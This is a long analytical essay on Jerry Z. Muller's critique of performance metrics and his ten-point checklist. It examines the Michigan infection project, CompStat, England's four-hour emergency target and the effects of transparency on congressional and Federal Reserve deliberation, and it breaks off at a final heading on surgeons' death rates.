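# Jerry Z. Muller on when to use metrics and when transparency harms performance

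## What Muller objects to and where he thinks metrics work

*The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), by the American historian Jerry Z. Muller, is about the harm organisations do when they replace experienced judgment with numerical measures of performance. A metric here is a numerical indicator of comparative performance based on standardised data, such as a school's test scores, the death rate among a surgeon's patients or a police district's count of serious crimes. Muller studies the intellectual history of capitalism and worked in the history department of the Catholic University of America in Washington from 1984 until he retired in 2020 (*Department of History Honors Professor Jerry Muller*, 2021). His case studies cover universities, schools, hospitals, policing, the military, business and philanthropy. In an interview for the podcast *Raj Persaud in conversation* (*The Tyranny of Metrics*,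 2019), he calls his book a work of synthesis and denies that it is a manifesto against measurement. The book ends with a checklist of ten questions for anyone considering using a metric.

### Metric fixation

Muller accepts measurement itself but objects to three beliefs that people tend to hold together. The first is that organisations can and should replace judgment, meaning assessment based on experience and knowledge of the particular case, with metrics. The second is that publishing the numbers makes an institution accountable. The third is that people work best when their rewards and penalties depend on their measured performance. These can be financial or, as Muller (2018) adds in an article adapted from the book, reputational, through rankings and ratings. He calls the combination metric fixation and defines it, as strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* quotes,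 as the "persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences". Because the definition includes the negative consequences, nobody could defend metric fixation, and the dispute in any given case is whether those consequences occurred and whether they outweighed the gains.

Two general laws explain why Muller expects bad consequences. In a 2015 essay for The American Interest, he cites the social psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who proposed in 1975 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law is more worrying because it covers damage to the work as well as to the measure.

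That damage takes two main forms. Gaming means raising a score in ways that don't serve the purpose it stands for. Muller recounts in *The Tyranny of Metrics* that when the English health department penalised hospitals whose emergency patients waited more than four hours, some hospitals kept new arrivals queuing in ambulances outside. Goal diversion is the shift of effort from an organisation's real purposes to whatever it measures, and it can happen without dishonesty. Under No Child Left Behind, the American schools law of 2001, pupils took yearly tests in a few subjects, and schools with poor results faced escalating penalties. Teachers moved class time from history, art and music to mathematics and English, so pupils' education could become narrower even if their scores were honestly earned.

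In The American Interest, Muller attributes the appeal of the three beliefs to managers who move between unrelated organisations and lack the detailed knowledge to judge the work in front of them, and to a decline of trust in institutions since the 1960s. Numbers look like a substitute for both knowledge and trust. *Fixing Metric Fixation* (2026), a review that first appeared in 2019, fairly corrects this account by noting that American public bodies in the early twentieth century suffered from nepotism, cronyism and corruption, and that reformers adopted metrics partly because officials' personal judgment had served the public badly. Any defence of judgment has to allow that some distrust is earned.

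### Diagnostic and high-stakes use

Muller argues that the same figures can help or harm, depending on how people use them. A police department uses a metric diagnostically when it studies crime reports to decide where to send its squad cars. Practitioners are then looking for problems and adjusting their own work. If the department promotes officers according to the rate of major crimes in their district, the use becomes high-stakes, and some officers will leave crimes unrecorded or record serious offences as misdemeanours. Muller says surgeons can likewise learn from comparing results among themselves, but may refuse difficult patients once the results are public.

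In these examples, outsiders join or replace practitioners as readers of the number, and at the same time the number begins to affect somebody's pay, career or standing. Muller mostly treats these changes as one, but one can happen without the other, and it matters for his argument which one causes the harm.

Muller's concern with who reads the number draws on an older distinction between knowledge that people can write down as rules and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how they gain by doing a job. The philosophers Michael Oakeshott and Michael Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek all made this distinction. Oakeshott gave the example of a cookbook, where an instruction to beat an egg helps only a reader who has already learned in a kitchen what that involves. Similarly, a senior surgeon who sees a colleague's death rate knows whether that colleague takes the desperate cases, while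 a ministry official with the same figures does not. Hayek also argued that an organisation that fixes its targets in advance leaves its staff little room to discover better ones.

Muller therefore thinks that the people who do the work should help design the measures. In The American Interest he recommends that organisations develop metrics from the bottom up and use them to show practitioners how they compare with their peers, recognising those who excel and helping those who lag. If organisations use the same metrics to decide employment and pay, he expects gaming or outright fraud almost every time. He also notes that compiling data leaves staff less time for their work.

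Muller is known as a critic of metrics, yet he concedes in the essay that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience and expertise. He argues that a doctor treating a rare disorder should rely on criteria drawn from many cases, because no single doctor sees enough of them to learn reliably what works. He adds that checklists have proved valuable in airline operation, rescue work, urban policing and nuclear safety. The rare disorder differs from a surgeon's scorecard in that the pooled data show which treatment works, not how good the doctor is. But one person's experience may also be too narrow a basis for judging performance, and this matters for the best of Muller's success stories.

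### The Keystone project and its English copy

That success is the Keystone project, which cut infections from central lines in Michigan's intensive care units. A central line is a narrow tube that doctors pass into a large vein until its tip lies near the heart, and it can let bacteria straight into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) estimated that these infections killed up to 28,000 intensive-care patients a year in the United States. In the project, which used no expensive technology, units trained staff in five practices already supported by good evidence: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Each unit stocked a cart with the supplies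 and worked from a checklist, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The teams received their infection counts every month and their rates every quarter.

The study covered 103 units and 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and stayed there, so at least half the units had no infections in a typical quarter. The mean, which the worst units pull upwards, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. In a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and teaching status, the final rate was 66 per cent below the starting rate.

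This was a cohort study without a control group. Every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date, so Pronovost and colleagues could not assign units at random, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data. Among the 53 units with continuous data, the fall was at least as large. The effect was probably real, since later research supplied some of the missing comparisons. In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) cite a study in which deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals relative to 364 others in the region, though deaths within thirty days showed no significant difference. They also cite a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals that used the programme improved more than the general trend.

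Muller thinks the metrics worked because they helped medical staff pursue a goal they shared as professionals. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) gives a fuller explanation, reconstructed afterwards. Two of its five authors had led the project and nobody had done fieldwork while it ran, so the paper offers an informed theory more than a test of one. Much of its account fits Muller's explanation. The leaders included people from intensive care whom clinicians trusted, and units wrote their own versions of the checklist. Teams met at residential workshops and talked on regular conference calls, where they increasingly set the agenda themselves. Each hospital saw its own rate beside anonymous figures for the others, and the leaders kept the rates from the public to preserve the teams' trust.

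Other parts of the account fit Muller's argument less well. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe the infection data as a "disciplinary force" and write of the programme's "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its figures, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the figures still did not come, they asked the unit to withdraw. None withdrew. Nurses had authority to stop a doctor mid-procedure, and some got their way by threatening to telephone the leaders. A few doctors telephoned the leaders to complain that the project was fomenting revolution among the nurses. As rates fell across the state, a lagging unit also risked losing face among its peers. Units' reputations therefore depended partly on their infection rates, although only within the profession. Hospitals could still have gamed the figures because they reported their own results, but infection-control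 staff from outside the units collected the data, which reduced the temptation.

England tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 units. Its adult units finished at 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's 1.4. But the units joined in four waves, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace. It was therefore unclear how much of the improvement the programme caused.

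Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the programme. Staff in one unit credited the programme with transforming their care, staff in five felt that it had strengthened existing efforts, and 11 units changed little. A government agency ran the English version. The organisers promised to use the data only for learning, but some clinicians suspected that it would lead to performance management or public shaming, and one consultant complained that the programme "was dumped on top of us from above". Some units with high rates dismissed the figures as poor data. Others took low rates as proof that they had nothing to fix, although their counts were not always accurate enough to show this. In the one transformed unit, an unexpectedly high rate shocked the staff into action, and a young consultant used the figures to build an alliance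 of doctors and nurses.

All this fits Muller's warning about measures imposed from outside, and it also shows that the mere suspicion of high stakes can spoil a diagnostic tool. But the English record also challenges his view, because reported infections kept falling under a regime with many of the features he expects to fail. The first English units to join started from a mean of 3.7, less than half of Michigan's 7.7, after years of central pressure that many staff considered harsh. Hospitals had been legally required to report certain bloodstream infections since 2001, inspectors had gained new powers in 2006, and by 2009 some hospitals' income depended partly on showing compliance. The two countries' rates are only roughly comparable, given the variation in detection and reporting that *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes, and nobody has separated the effect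 of the pressure from that of new equipment or a changing professional consensus.

### A crime map and a market price

In Michigan, insiders read the numbers and the formal stakes stayed low. CompStat, which the New York police began using to map crime in the 1990s, is a useful comparison because the readers stayed much the same while the stakes rose. Commanders at first used its detailed maps to send officers where they were most needed. The system gets some of the credit for the city's large fall in violent crime, though how much is disputed. Over time, as *Fixing Metric Fixation* retells Muller's account, the purpose shifted from deploying officers to lowering each commander's figures. Commanders passed the pressure on to their subordinates by setting quotas. Officers recorded lesser charges to keep the violent crime rate low, and they stopped and frisked people mechanically, with little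 regard for the legal requirements.

Police officers read the data both before and after the change, so having insiders as readers gave little protection once commanders had to answer for the totals. Muller combines the question of who reads the data with the question of what is at stake, but the stakes seem to cause more of the harm here. Keystone's example also suggests this, since its leaders took care to limit the consequences of a bad rate.

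A Baltimore example in The American Interest also shows that a metric can mislead even when nobody falsifies it. Ed Burns, a former narcotics detective who later co-created the television series *The Wire*, wanted to build long cases against leading drug dealers. His superiors preferred to arrest five teenagers a day on street corners, because every arrest counted the same. The arrest total could therefore rise while the drug trade carried on.

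In *The Tyranny of Metrics*, Muller gives an unusual example of a good metric from Afghanistan. David Kilcullen, an Australian specialist in counter-insurgency, proposed using the market price of vegetables grown elsewhere as a proxy for how safe people in a district felt, which is hard to measure directly. As Muller reports the reasoning, Afghanistan is a farming economy whose crops differ from district to district, and a trader who brings in produce from outside must carry it over insecure roads, sell it, and take the money home again. Each stage carries a risk, and the trader charges for it. The price of non-local vegetables should therefore rise when the roads become more dangerous and fall when traders feel safer.

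Using vegetable prices to judge a district's security takes local knowledge. An analyst has to know which vegetables come from outside the district, and has to rule out a bad harvest or dearer fuel before blaming insurgents for a high price. Traders set the price for their own reasons and gain nothing by making a district look peaceful, an advantage that Muller's other examples lack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, adopted the body count as an index of progress in Vietnam, but few generals in the field thought it valid, and many knew that the counts were exaggerated or invented. If an army began to promote officers for lowering vegetable prices, some of them would probably subsidise transport to do so.

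### Chivers's objection

Muller's general lesson is that metrics work when professionals accept the goal, insiders read the numbers, and little pay or reputation depends on them. Early CompStat fits this description, and Keystone does too, with the reservations above. Kilcullen's vegetable prices fit it more loosely, since the traders have not agreed to any goal and do not know that anyone is watching.

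The first condition is the weak one. Carmela Chivers (2018), in *What counts, and what gets counted*, a review for the Australian magazine *Inside Story*, notes that many clinicians at first opposed the infection checklist because they felt it undermined their professional autonomy. Before the project, the common view was that such infections were inevitable. She argues that infection rates would have stayed high if hospitals had relied on individual doctors' experience and judgment. (She puts the annual deaths at 32,000, somewhat above the original study's estimate.) She also complains that Muller never properly explains how to judge performance without imperfect numbers, and never admits that the benefits of such numbers may exceed their drawbacks.

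She is right about the history. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that intensive-care clinicians initially played down both the importance of the infections and the chance of preventing them. Doctors complained that the checklist might make them look stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses feared being berated if they spoke up. The leaders overcame this partly by telling stories, above all that of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also used data showing how widely rates varied between units, which made it hard to keep believing that every unit was already doing its best.

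Muller can partly reply that the people who overrode the doubters were themselves respected clinicians using evidence from their own field, so the profession corrected its members without an outside manager. His 2015 concession gives him a better reply. In the study by Pronovost and colleagues, the median unit recorded two infections during the baseline period of about three months. Nobody can tell from two cases whether a unit's rate is normal, let alone whether it could be zero. The doctors were like a physician facing a rare disorder, and by Muller's own rule they should have deferred to pooled data.

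The reply defends Muller's view only by changing it. He treats agreement on the goal as a condition for using a metric well, but in Michigan much of that agreement came after the measuring started, and partly because of it. Waiting for doctors to accept the goal could have long delayed a hospital's count of infections.

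## The ten points of the checklist

Muller gives his practical advice in the checklist that closes the book. Philanthropy Daily quotes all ten points in a review and calls them "questions and reminders". The first eight are questions or tell the reader to ask one, and the last two begin with "remember". Muller explains most of them in *A Cure for our Fixation on Metrics*, an essay he adapted from the book for the Wall Street Journal in January 2018. The order matters because the first four points are about whether to measure at all, and a bad answer to any of them can end the inquiry before anyone designs a metric.

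### Whether to measure

Muller first asks what kind of information the metric would capture. Measurement is most reliable for things that resemble inanimate matter, which is why engineers and natural scientists cannot do without it. People change their behaviour when they know they are being measured, and they skew the result more when rewards or penalties depend on it. In the book Muller adds that these reactions can also help, since people who agree with the goal tend to respond in ways that make the measure more valid. Measurement therefore works worst when the people being measured could lose by the results and do not share the goal.

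The second question is how useful the information is. Muller suspects that the easiest things to measure are often the least important, and he tells readers to ask whether the figure is a good proxy for what they want to know. If it isn't, they are "probably better off not measuring it". One of his examples, which Philanthropy Daily quotes, is the share of a charity's budget that goes on administration and fundraising. Donors treat low overheads as a sign of effectiveness because the figure is easy to find, while a charity's results are hard to measure. Charities then spend too little on their own organisation and become worse at their work.

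Muller's third question is how useful more metrics would be, since the usefulness of one metric does not justify adding another. As chair of his history department, he saw department heads drawn into a "data arms race". strategy+business recounts that someone urged him to add statistical appendices to a report because it would otherwise look less rigorous than those of other departments. David Didau, an education writer, applies the checklist to schools in Learning Spy's *A measurement checklist* (2018). He argues that measures of human performance are good at revealing outliers, such as misconduct or incompetence, but may reveal little about average or good work. Most schools are small enough that their leaders already know who is struggling, so a new metric takes up every teacher's time to confirm what the head suspected.

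Fourth, Muller asks what an organisation would lose by not relying on standardised measurement. There is less reason to measure if people have other ways to judge performance. He suggests that parents' requests for a particular teacher are probably a useful sign of good teaching, whether or not it shows in test scores, and that a charity's beneficiaries may be the best judges of its results. But these alternatives are proxies too. Some parents may prefer a teacher who marks generously, and if a school paid teachers by the number of requests, more teachers would do so. This is the only point at which the reader has to consider the harm of not measuring, and Muller's examples make that harm look small, although it was large in Michigan's intensive care units.

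### Purpose, cost and design

The fifth question is what purpose the measurement will serve, "or to put it another way, to whom will the information be made transparent?" Muller treats purpose and audience as the same thing here, although CompStat shows that the stakes can rise while the same people see the data. Diagnostic use counts in favour of measuring, and high-stakes use counts against it.

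The sixth question is what resources acquiring the metrics will require. Muller is thinking mainly of staff time, and he notes that even a useful measure may not justify the resources spent on it.

Next he tells readers to ask why the people at the top want performance metrics. He suspects that they lack detailed knowledge of the work. In an interview with the software company SAP, he adds that this is partly because companies have removed many of the middle managers who had direct experience of making products and dealing with people. He would bring some of those managers back. ACC Docket's *Taming the Tyranny of Metrics*, an article for company lawyers, suggests hiring from within as another remedy. If leaders could get the knowledge they lack from colleagues, that counts against a new metric. Sometimes they can't, for example when a new head arrives after a scandal and has good reason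 to doubt what colleagues say.

The eighth question is who will develop the measures and how. Muller wants practitioners to help design them, and a representative group of practitioners to keep helping to evaluate the data. He thinks a system of measured performance works only to the extent that the people under it believe in its worth, so a metric designed without any staff involvement is at a disadvantage from the start.

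The ninth point is that even the best measures are open to corruption and goal diversion. Muller illustrates it with three ways of paying doctors. If a hospital pays for each procedure, doctors have a reason to perform too many. If it pays for each patient, they have a reason to skimp on procedures that take time. If it pays for successful outcomes, they are likely to start creaming, taking the easy cases and avoiding the difficult ones. Didau gives an example from schools that involves no money. Teachers who must log every incident of bad behaviour on a computer may start to overlook incidents because they don't have time to log them. Muller says that a measure with foreseeable faults may still be worth using, and that weighing the trade-off is a matter of judgment.

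Muller's last point is that not all problems can be solved, and even fewer can be solved by metrics. The reviewer for Comment admits that their first instinct on reading his criticism of college rankings was to look for ways to adjust the measurement. But if a second or third version of a metric has failed for the same reason as the first, measurement may not be able to solve the problem.

### England's four-hour target

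England's four-hour rule for emergency patients is a hard case for this advice, because researchers have found both extensive gaming and a large benefit. From 2004, all English public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target fell to 95 per cent in November 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by the economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), reports that managers who consistently missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. It also reports that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, when the average payment it received for an emergency patient was $140.

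Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the wider system of English health targets "targets and terror". Under it, the official share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using them. Bevan and Hood also collect evidence that, to achieve this, some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. The queues of ambulances outside hospitals may have delayed help for other seriously ill people, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which someone died. Under a related target, which gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each patient they admitted, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

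Patients also reported longer waits than the official figures showed. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially dealt with 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had waited less than that. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) cite this discrepancy in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, in their account of how organisations game metrics. In 2004–05 the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because patients may misremember a wait or count it from an earlier moment than the hospital does. The eight-point rise in the survey figure also suggests that waits did get shorter. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

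Gruber and colleagues asked whether the target improved patients' health. They had no systematic data from before the policy and no exempt English hospitals for comparison, so they estimated the target's effect from the distribution of waiting times. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, and a graph of the waits shows a sharp spike just before four hours. To estimate waits without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph they assumed it did not affect, below 180 minutes and above 400, and extended the curve across the gap. By this estimate, the target shortened waits in the affected range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients whose waits it brought under four hours.

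Measuring the effect on deaths took another step. People with long waits tend to be more seriously ill, so moving some of them into the group that left between three and four hours would raise that group's death rate even if nobody's care had changed. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that this reshuffling alone would produce:

expected rate = ρ × r₁ + (1 − ρ) × r₂

Here ρ is the share of the group who would have left before four hours anyway, r₁ is their estimated death rate without the target, and r₂ is the estimated death rate without the target for the patients it moved. The effect of the target is the difference between the observed and expected rates.

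The observed rate of death within 30 days was lower by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. After a year the reduction had shrunk to 3.1 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then anyway. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target saved 17,800 patients in 2012–13, meaning that they survived for at least 30 days. The version published in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2023 keeps the 21-minute and 14 per cent figures.

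The economists also found distortion. Hospital admissions rose by 12 per cent among the affected patients, with no significant increase in procedures or length of stay. Many of the extra admissions therefore seem to have been placeholders that stopped the clock, but they still cost the government money. If the benefit lasted only one year, each year of life saved cost about $43,000, slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 that British authorities used as a benchmark. Outright falsification seems to have been rare by this time, as the pattern of final digits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded times.

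Shorter waits explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Deaths fell most among patients with the most severe diagnoses. Their waits had shortened most, but their admissions had risen no more than other patients'. When the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell about as much. Deaths from strokes and respiratory disease fell, while deaths from cancer, where a few hours matter less, did not change significantly. The economists concede in VoxEU that these comparisons do not prove causation. A later study of more than five million patients in England is consistent with them. It found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased* risk.

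The main estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom the target moved were like those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how many had come by ambulance. The patients who moved had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. A more serious limitation is that the data cover only people who reached an emergency department. They leave out anyone who died waiting for an ambulance that was queuing outside a hospital, and anyone who suffered because a hospital cancelled an operation. The worst gaming that Bevan and Hood describe also happened several years before these data begin. The 14 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the time limit helped patients inside the departments, but it does not cover all of the policy's effects.

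### Whether the checklist would have ruled the target out

The first four points would probably not have ruled out the target. Staff could influence when the clock started and stopped, so some distortion was predictable, but waiting time is a reasonable proxy where delay can kill. The case for another metric was weaker, since the government already rated hospitals on about 50 kinds of target. The obvious alternative to measurement was to trust emergency staff to decide how fast to work. But Gruber and colleagues conclude that, without the target, departments were not making the best decisions about waiting times. One possible reason is that doctors often cannot tell which arriving patients need rapid treatment, so hurrying everyone helps the few who do.

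The target does badly on the next four points. Its results were public, and managers' jobs depended on them. Hospitals bought software to track each patient's wait, and most departments employed people to monitor waiting times. Central government demanded the measurement and also set the limit. Gaming, the subject of the ninth point, followed. Someone carefully applying Muller's checklist in 2000 would probably have rejected the target or kept the figures for internal use.

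Muller also allows for the opposite decision, since he accepts that a measure may be worth its foreseeable harm. A minister could have judged that shorter waits were worth some gaming. But the minister would have had to decide without the mortality estimate, which first appeared in 2018, and Muller's points on stakes, cost and design would all have counted against that decision.

Using the figures only internally might not have produced the same benefit. In their comparison, Gruber and colleagues hold staffing and the monitoring systems constant and remove only the incentive to finish within four hours. By their estimate, patients gained from the pressure itself, beyond any gain from tracking waits. This is awkward for Muller, who expects the pressure to cause harm. But the estimate does not show that government pressure was the only way to get the result, since none of these hospitals tried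 the Michigan method, in which respected clinicians lead the effort and units compare their results in private.

### Review, weights and judgment

Someone who goes through the ten points before adopting a metric will still learn much about it only afterwards. Emily Gorcenski, a data scientist and consultant, makes this objection in her 2021 review *Book Report*, where she writes that feedback cycles are "completely missing from the book". She says that using metrics properly involves checking regularly and rigorously whether they still apply and still work, and she calls Muller's method for assessing them naive.

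She overstates the case a little, because Muller does want staff to keep helping evaluate the data. But he does not tell an organisation to set a date for deciding whether to keep the metric, or to settle beforehand what evidence would make it drop the metric. For the four-hour target, a review could have compared the official figures with the patient survey every year and checked whether ambulances were queuing. It could also have looked for a change in deaths, which might have given the target's defenders their best argument more than a decade earlier.

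The checklist also has no weights or thresholds, so two managers could give the same ten answers and reach opposite decisions. Roth, who finds it "a little long and convoluted", reduces it to the rule that metrics work best when professionals and managers use them internally for common goals. That rule is easier to apply, but it would have excluded the four-hour target.

Muller has a good reply to the demand for weights on the checklist's points. If a manager scored each point and added up the scores, a number would again replace judgment, and the idea that numbers can do this is the first belief he attacks. A manager who wanted the metric could also score it generously. Muller concludes, in a passage quoted by strategy+business, that metrics should inform judgment, and that judgment includes "knowing how much weight to give to metrics".

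Setting a date for review does not answer Gorcenski, because the decision still depends on judgment, though with better evidence. It also leaves open whose judgment should count. Muller addresses his Wall Street Journal essay to readers who can set policy, and these are often the people he suspects of knowing too little about the work. In Michigan, a nurse who saw a doctor skip a step on the infection checklist could stop the procedure, but nobody can see a minister skip the question of whether a figure is useful. In keeping with Muller's advice, staff could answer the ten points separately, and leaders could explain in writing where they disagree.

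## The argument that transparency can harm performance

An organisation can be transparent to outsiders in two ways, which Muller does not distinguish in the fifth point of his checklist, about who will see the information. It can publish scores, such as the death rate among a surgeon's patients or a school's exam results, or it can reveal its deliberation, meaning the drafts, offers and arguments that led to a decision. Most of *The Tyranny of Metrics* concerns scores. Muller discusses deliberation in a ten-page chapter, *When Transparency Is the Enemy of Performance*, which is separate from the case studies and headed "Excursus".

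Muller objects both to publishing performance scores and to making negotiations public, but the two practices do harm in different ways. A surgeon who fears a bad score may turn away a very sick patient, while a negotiator who fears a public transcript may never mention the concession that would have led to an agreement. Evidence that one practice does harm therefore doesn't show whether the other does.

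### The argument of chapter 14

The chapter argues that some work goes well only if people can try out positions they may later drop, offer concessions and leave awkward points vague. Publicity makes this risky, because opponents can hold someone to a half-formed idea and supporters can treat a concession as a betrayal. People who expect publicity therefore do these things less, and the work gets worse. It concludes that this loss can exceed what the public gains from being able to hold them to account.

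In a passage that Comment quotes, Muller argues that states, like married couples, often need formulas that allow each side to "save face or retain self-esteem", and he warns, "Clarity and publicity kill." The comparison fails as an argument for limiting publicity, because a couple does not answer to voters. Researchers can test whether publicity changes how people behave and whether their work suffers, but whether to limit publicity also depends on how much accountability is worth.

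### Bargaining in Congress

A budget deal usually requires each party to give up something its supporters care about. A Republican negotiator might accept a tax rise if Democrats accept spending cuts. If the offer becomes public before the Democrats respond, the negotiator's supporters hear only about the tax rise and may block the deal. The political scientists Sarah Binder and Frances Lee argue that leaks undermined attempts at a large deficit-reduction deal in 2011 and 2012. Francis Fukuyama, in a post for The American Interest, argues more broadly that excessive transparency undercuts deliberation, deters good people from entering government and makes deals very difficult.

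Bass, Brian and Eisen, who advocate open government, reply with two counterexamples in *Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong* (2014). In 2011 Congress asked six Republicans and six Democrats, known as the Super Committee, to agree on $1.5 trillion of deficit reduction. They worked almost entirely in secret and still failed, because they disagreed about taxes and the role of government. The Congress of 2009–10 had been one of the most productive in recent years under essentially the same rules on openness, passing an economic stimulus, a health-care reform and new financial regulation.

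Bass and colleagues also counted laws before and after Congress admitted television cameras. The Senate admitted them in 1986 and enacted nearly as many laws in the next three Congresses as in the previous three. In the House, which admitted them in 1979, the average fell from 492 laws per Congress to 399, though the decline had started earlier. The steepest fall came in 2011, when cameras had been running in both chambers for decades.

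These examples show that secrecy does not guarantee a deal and that cameras do not prevent legislation. But Muller's argument requires only that some deals cannot happen without privacy, and Congress never gave up its privacy. Bass and colleagues themselves stress that members can talk freely over a meal or on a golf course, and that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government documents, does not apply to Congress. So the productive lawmakers of 2009–10 could still talk in private, even though there were cameras in the chamber.

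Bruce Cain, a Stanford political scientist whose rejoinder Fukuyama reprints, calls comparing the number of laws passed before and after the cameras a weak test. A count of laws has the same fault as Baltimore's count of arrests, since a minor land bill adds as much to the total as a reform of health care. Cain also points out that Bass and colleagues accept the need for some secrecy. They and Muller disagree mainly about whether American government already has enough.

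### The leaked cables and the surveillance files

Diplomacy fits Muller's argument well. Ambassadors are most useful to their government when they write frankly about foreign leaders and pass on what people tell them in confidence. In 2010 WikiLeaks began to publish about 250,000 American diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied. Diplomats who expect another leak have reason to write blandly, and foreign officials have reason to stop confiding in them.

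Secrecy serves a different purpose in intelligence than in deliberation. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. Surveillance depends on the target's ignorance rather than on ambiguity or saving face, and a target who learns of the method can switch to another way of communicating. The case for secrecy in intelligence could therefore hold even if Muller were wrong about deliberation.

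Gorcenski reports that Muller thinks the two leaks damaged the United States government's reputation and its ability to operate. She calls this claim debatable and says it is his only argument for reducing transparency. The second criticism is unfair, given what he writes about ambiguity, and she accepts part of his case herself. She writes that people need a private setting to try out ideas, and gives the example of a retreat that the dysfunctional city council of Charlottesville, Virginia, held to improve relations among its members. The law required the council to hold it in public, and people mocked it on Twitter. Gorcenski doubts that meeting privately would have made the council effective, but she also wonders whether a public session could have achieved anything.

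Her argument about the leaks is stronger. A government can lose its reputation because people have learned something true about it, and that loss may be deserved. Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice in 2015. Anyone weighing the harm of his disclosures has to weigh this benefit too.

Secrecy was also common. Bass and colleagues cite an official count of more than 80 million decisions to classify American documents in 2013. Even Cain, who shares many of Muller's worries about open deliberation, gives the law on foreign intelligence surveillance as an example of secrecy that may have gone too far.

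### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, provides a better test of how publicity affects deliberation. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, has 19 members and meets eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same for future meetings. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress he feared that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

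Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared what members said before and after the discovery, using 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006. To measure what each statement was about, they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The model treats each statement as a mixture of topics:

probability that a word in statement d is v = Σₖ θ(d,k) × β(k,v)

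Here θ(d,k) is the share of statement d that belongs to topic k, and β(k,v) is the probability of the word v within that topic. The economists could use these shares to measure whether a member discussed many topics or only a few.

Hansen and colleagues compared how less experienced members changed after 1993 with how more experienced members changed. Newcomers still had reputations to make, so publicity should have affected them more. Simply comparing all members before and after 1993 could mislead, because the economy also changed and gave them different things to discuss, whereas both groups faced the same economy.

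The effects differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the first part, members gave their views of the economy after weeks of preparation. Newcomers used more figures and covered more topics once they expected publication, which suggests that they had prepared better. In the second part, Greenspan set out the policy he preferred and the others responded. Once newcomers expected publication, they spoke less often in this part, kept to fewer topics and voiced less disagreement. Across the committee, meetings became more scripted and less interactive.

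To compare the benefit of better preparation with the harm of greater conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by whether their colleagues went on to discuss the topics they raised. After 1993, newcomers became more influential, particularly over Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit was at least as large as the harm. This evidence is indirect, because colleagues can take up a newcomer's topics without setting better interest rates.

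Some disagreement may also have moved out of the transcribed meetings. Calomiris (2020) writes that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Seven of the committee's 19 members are governors based in Washington, and the other 12 are presidents of regional banks. He reports that governors dissented in votes 204 times between 1957 and 1993 and four times in the next 20 years. The vote counts don't show that the transcripts caused this change. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that Greenspan met individual governors before meetings, but their results are stronger for the regional presidents alone, who had fewer chances to talk with him privately.

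The study supports Muller's view that publicity makes people less willing to disagree, but not the further claim that the work gets worse, since members also came better prepared. The change was mild compared with a leak or a live broadcast, because the committee still met in private and nobody outside could read the transcripts for five years.

### Surgeons' death rates

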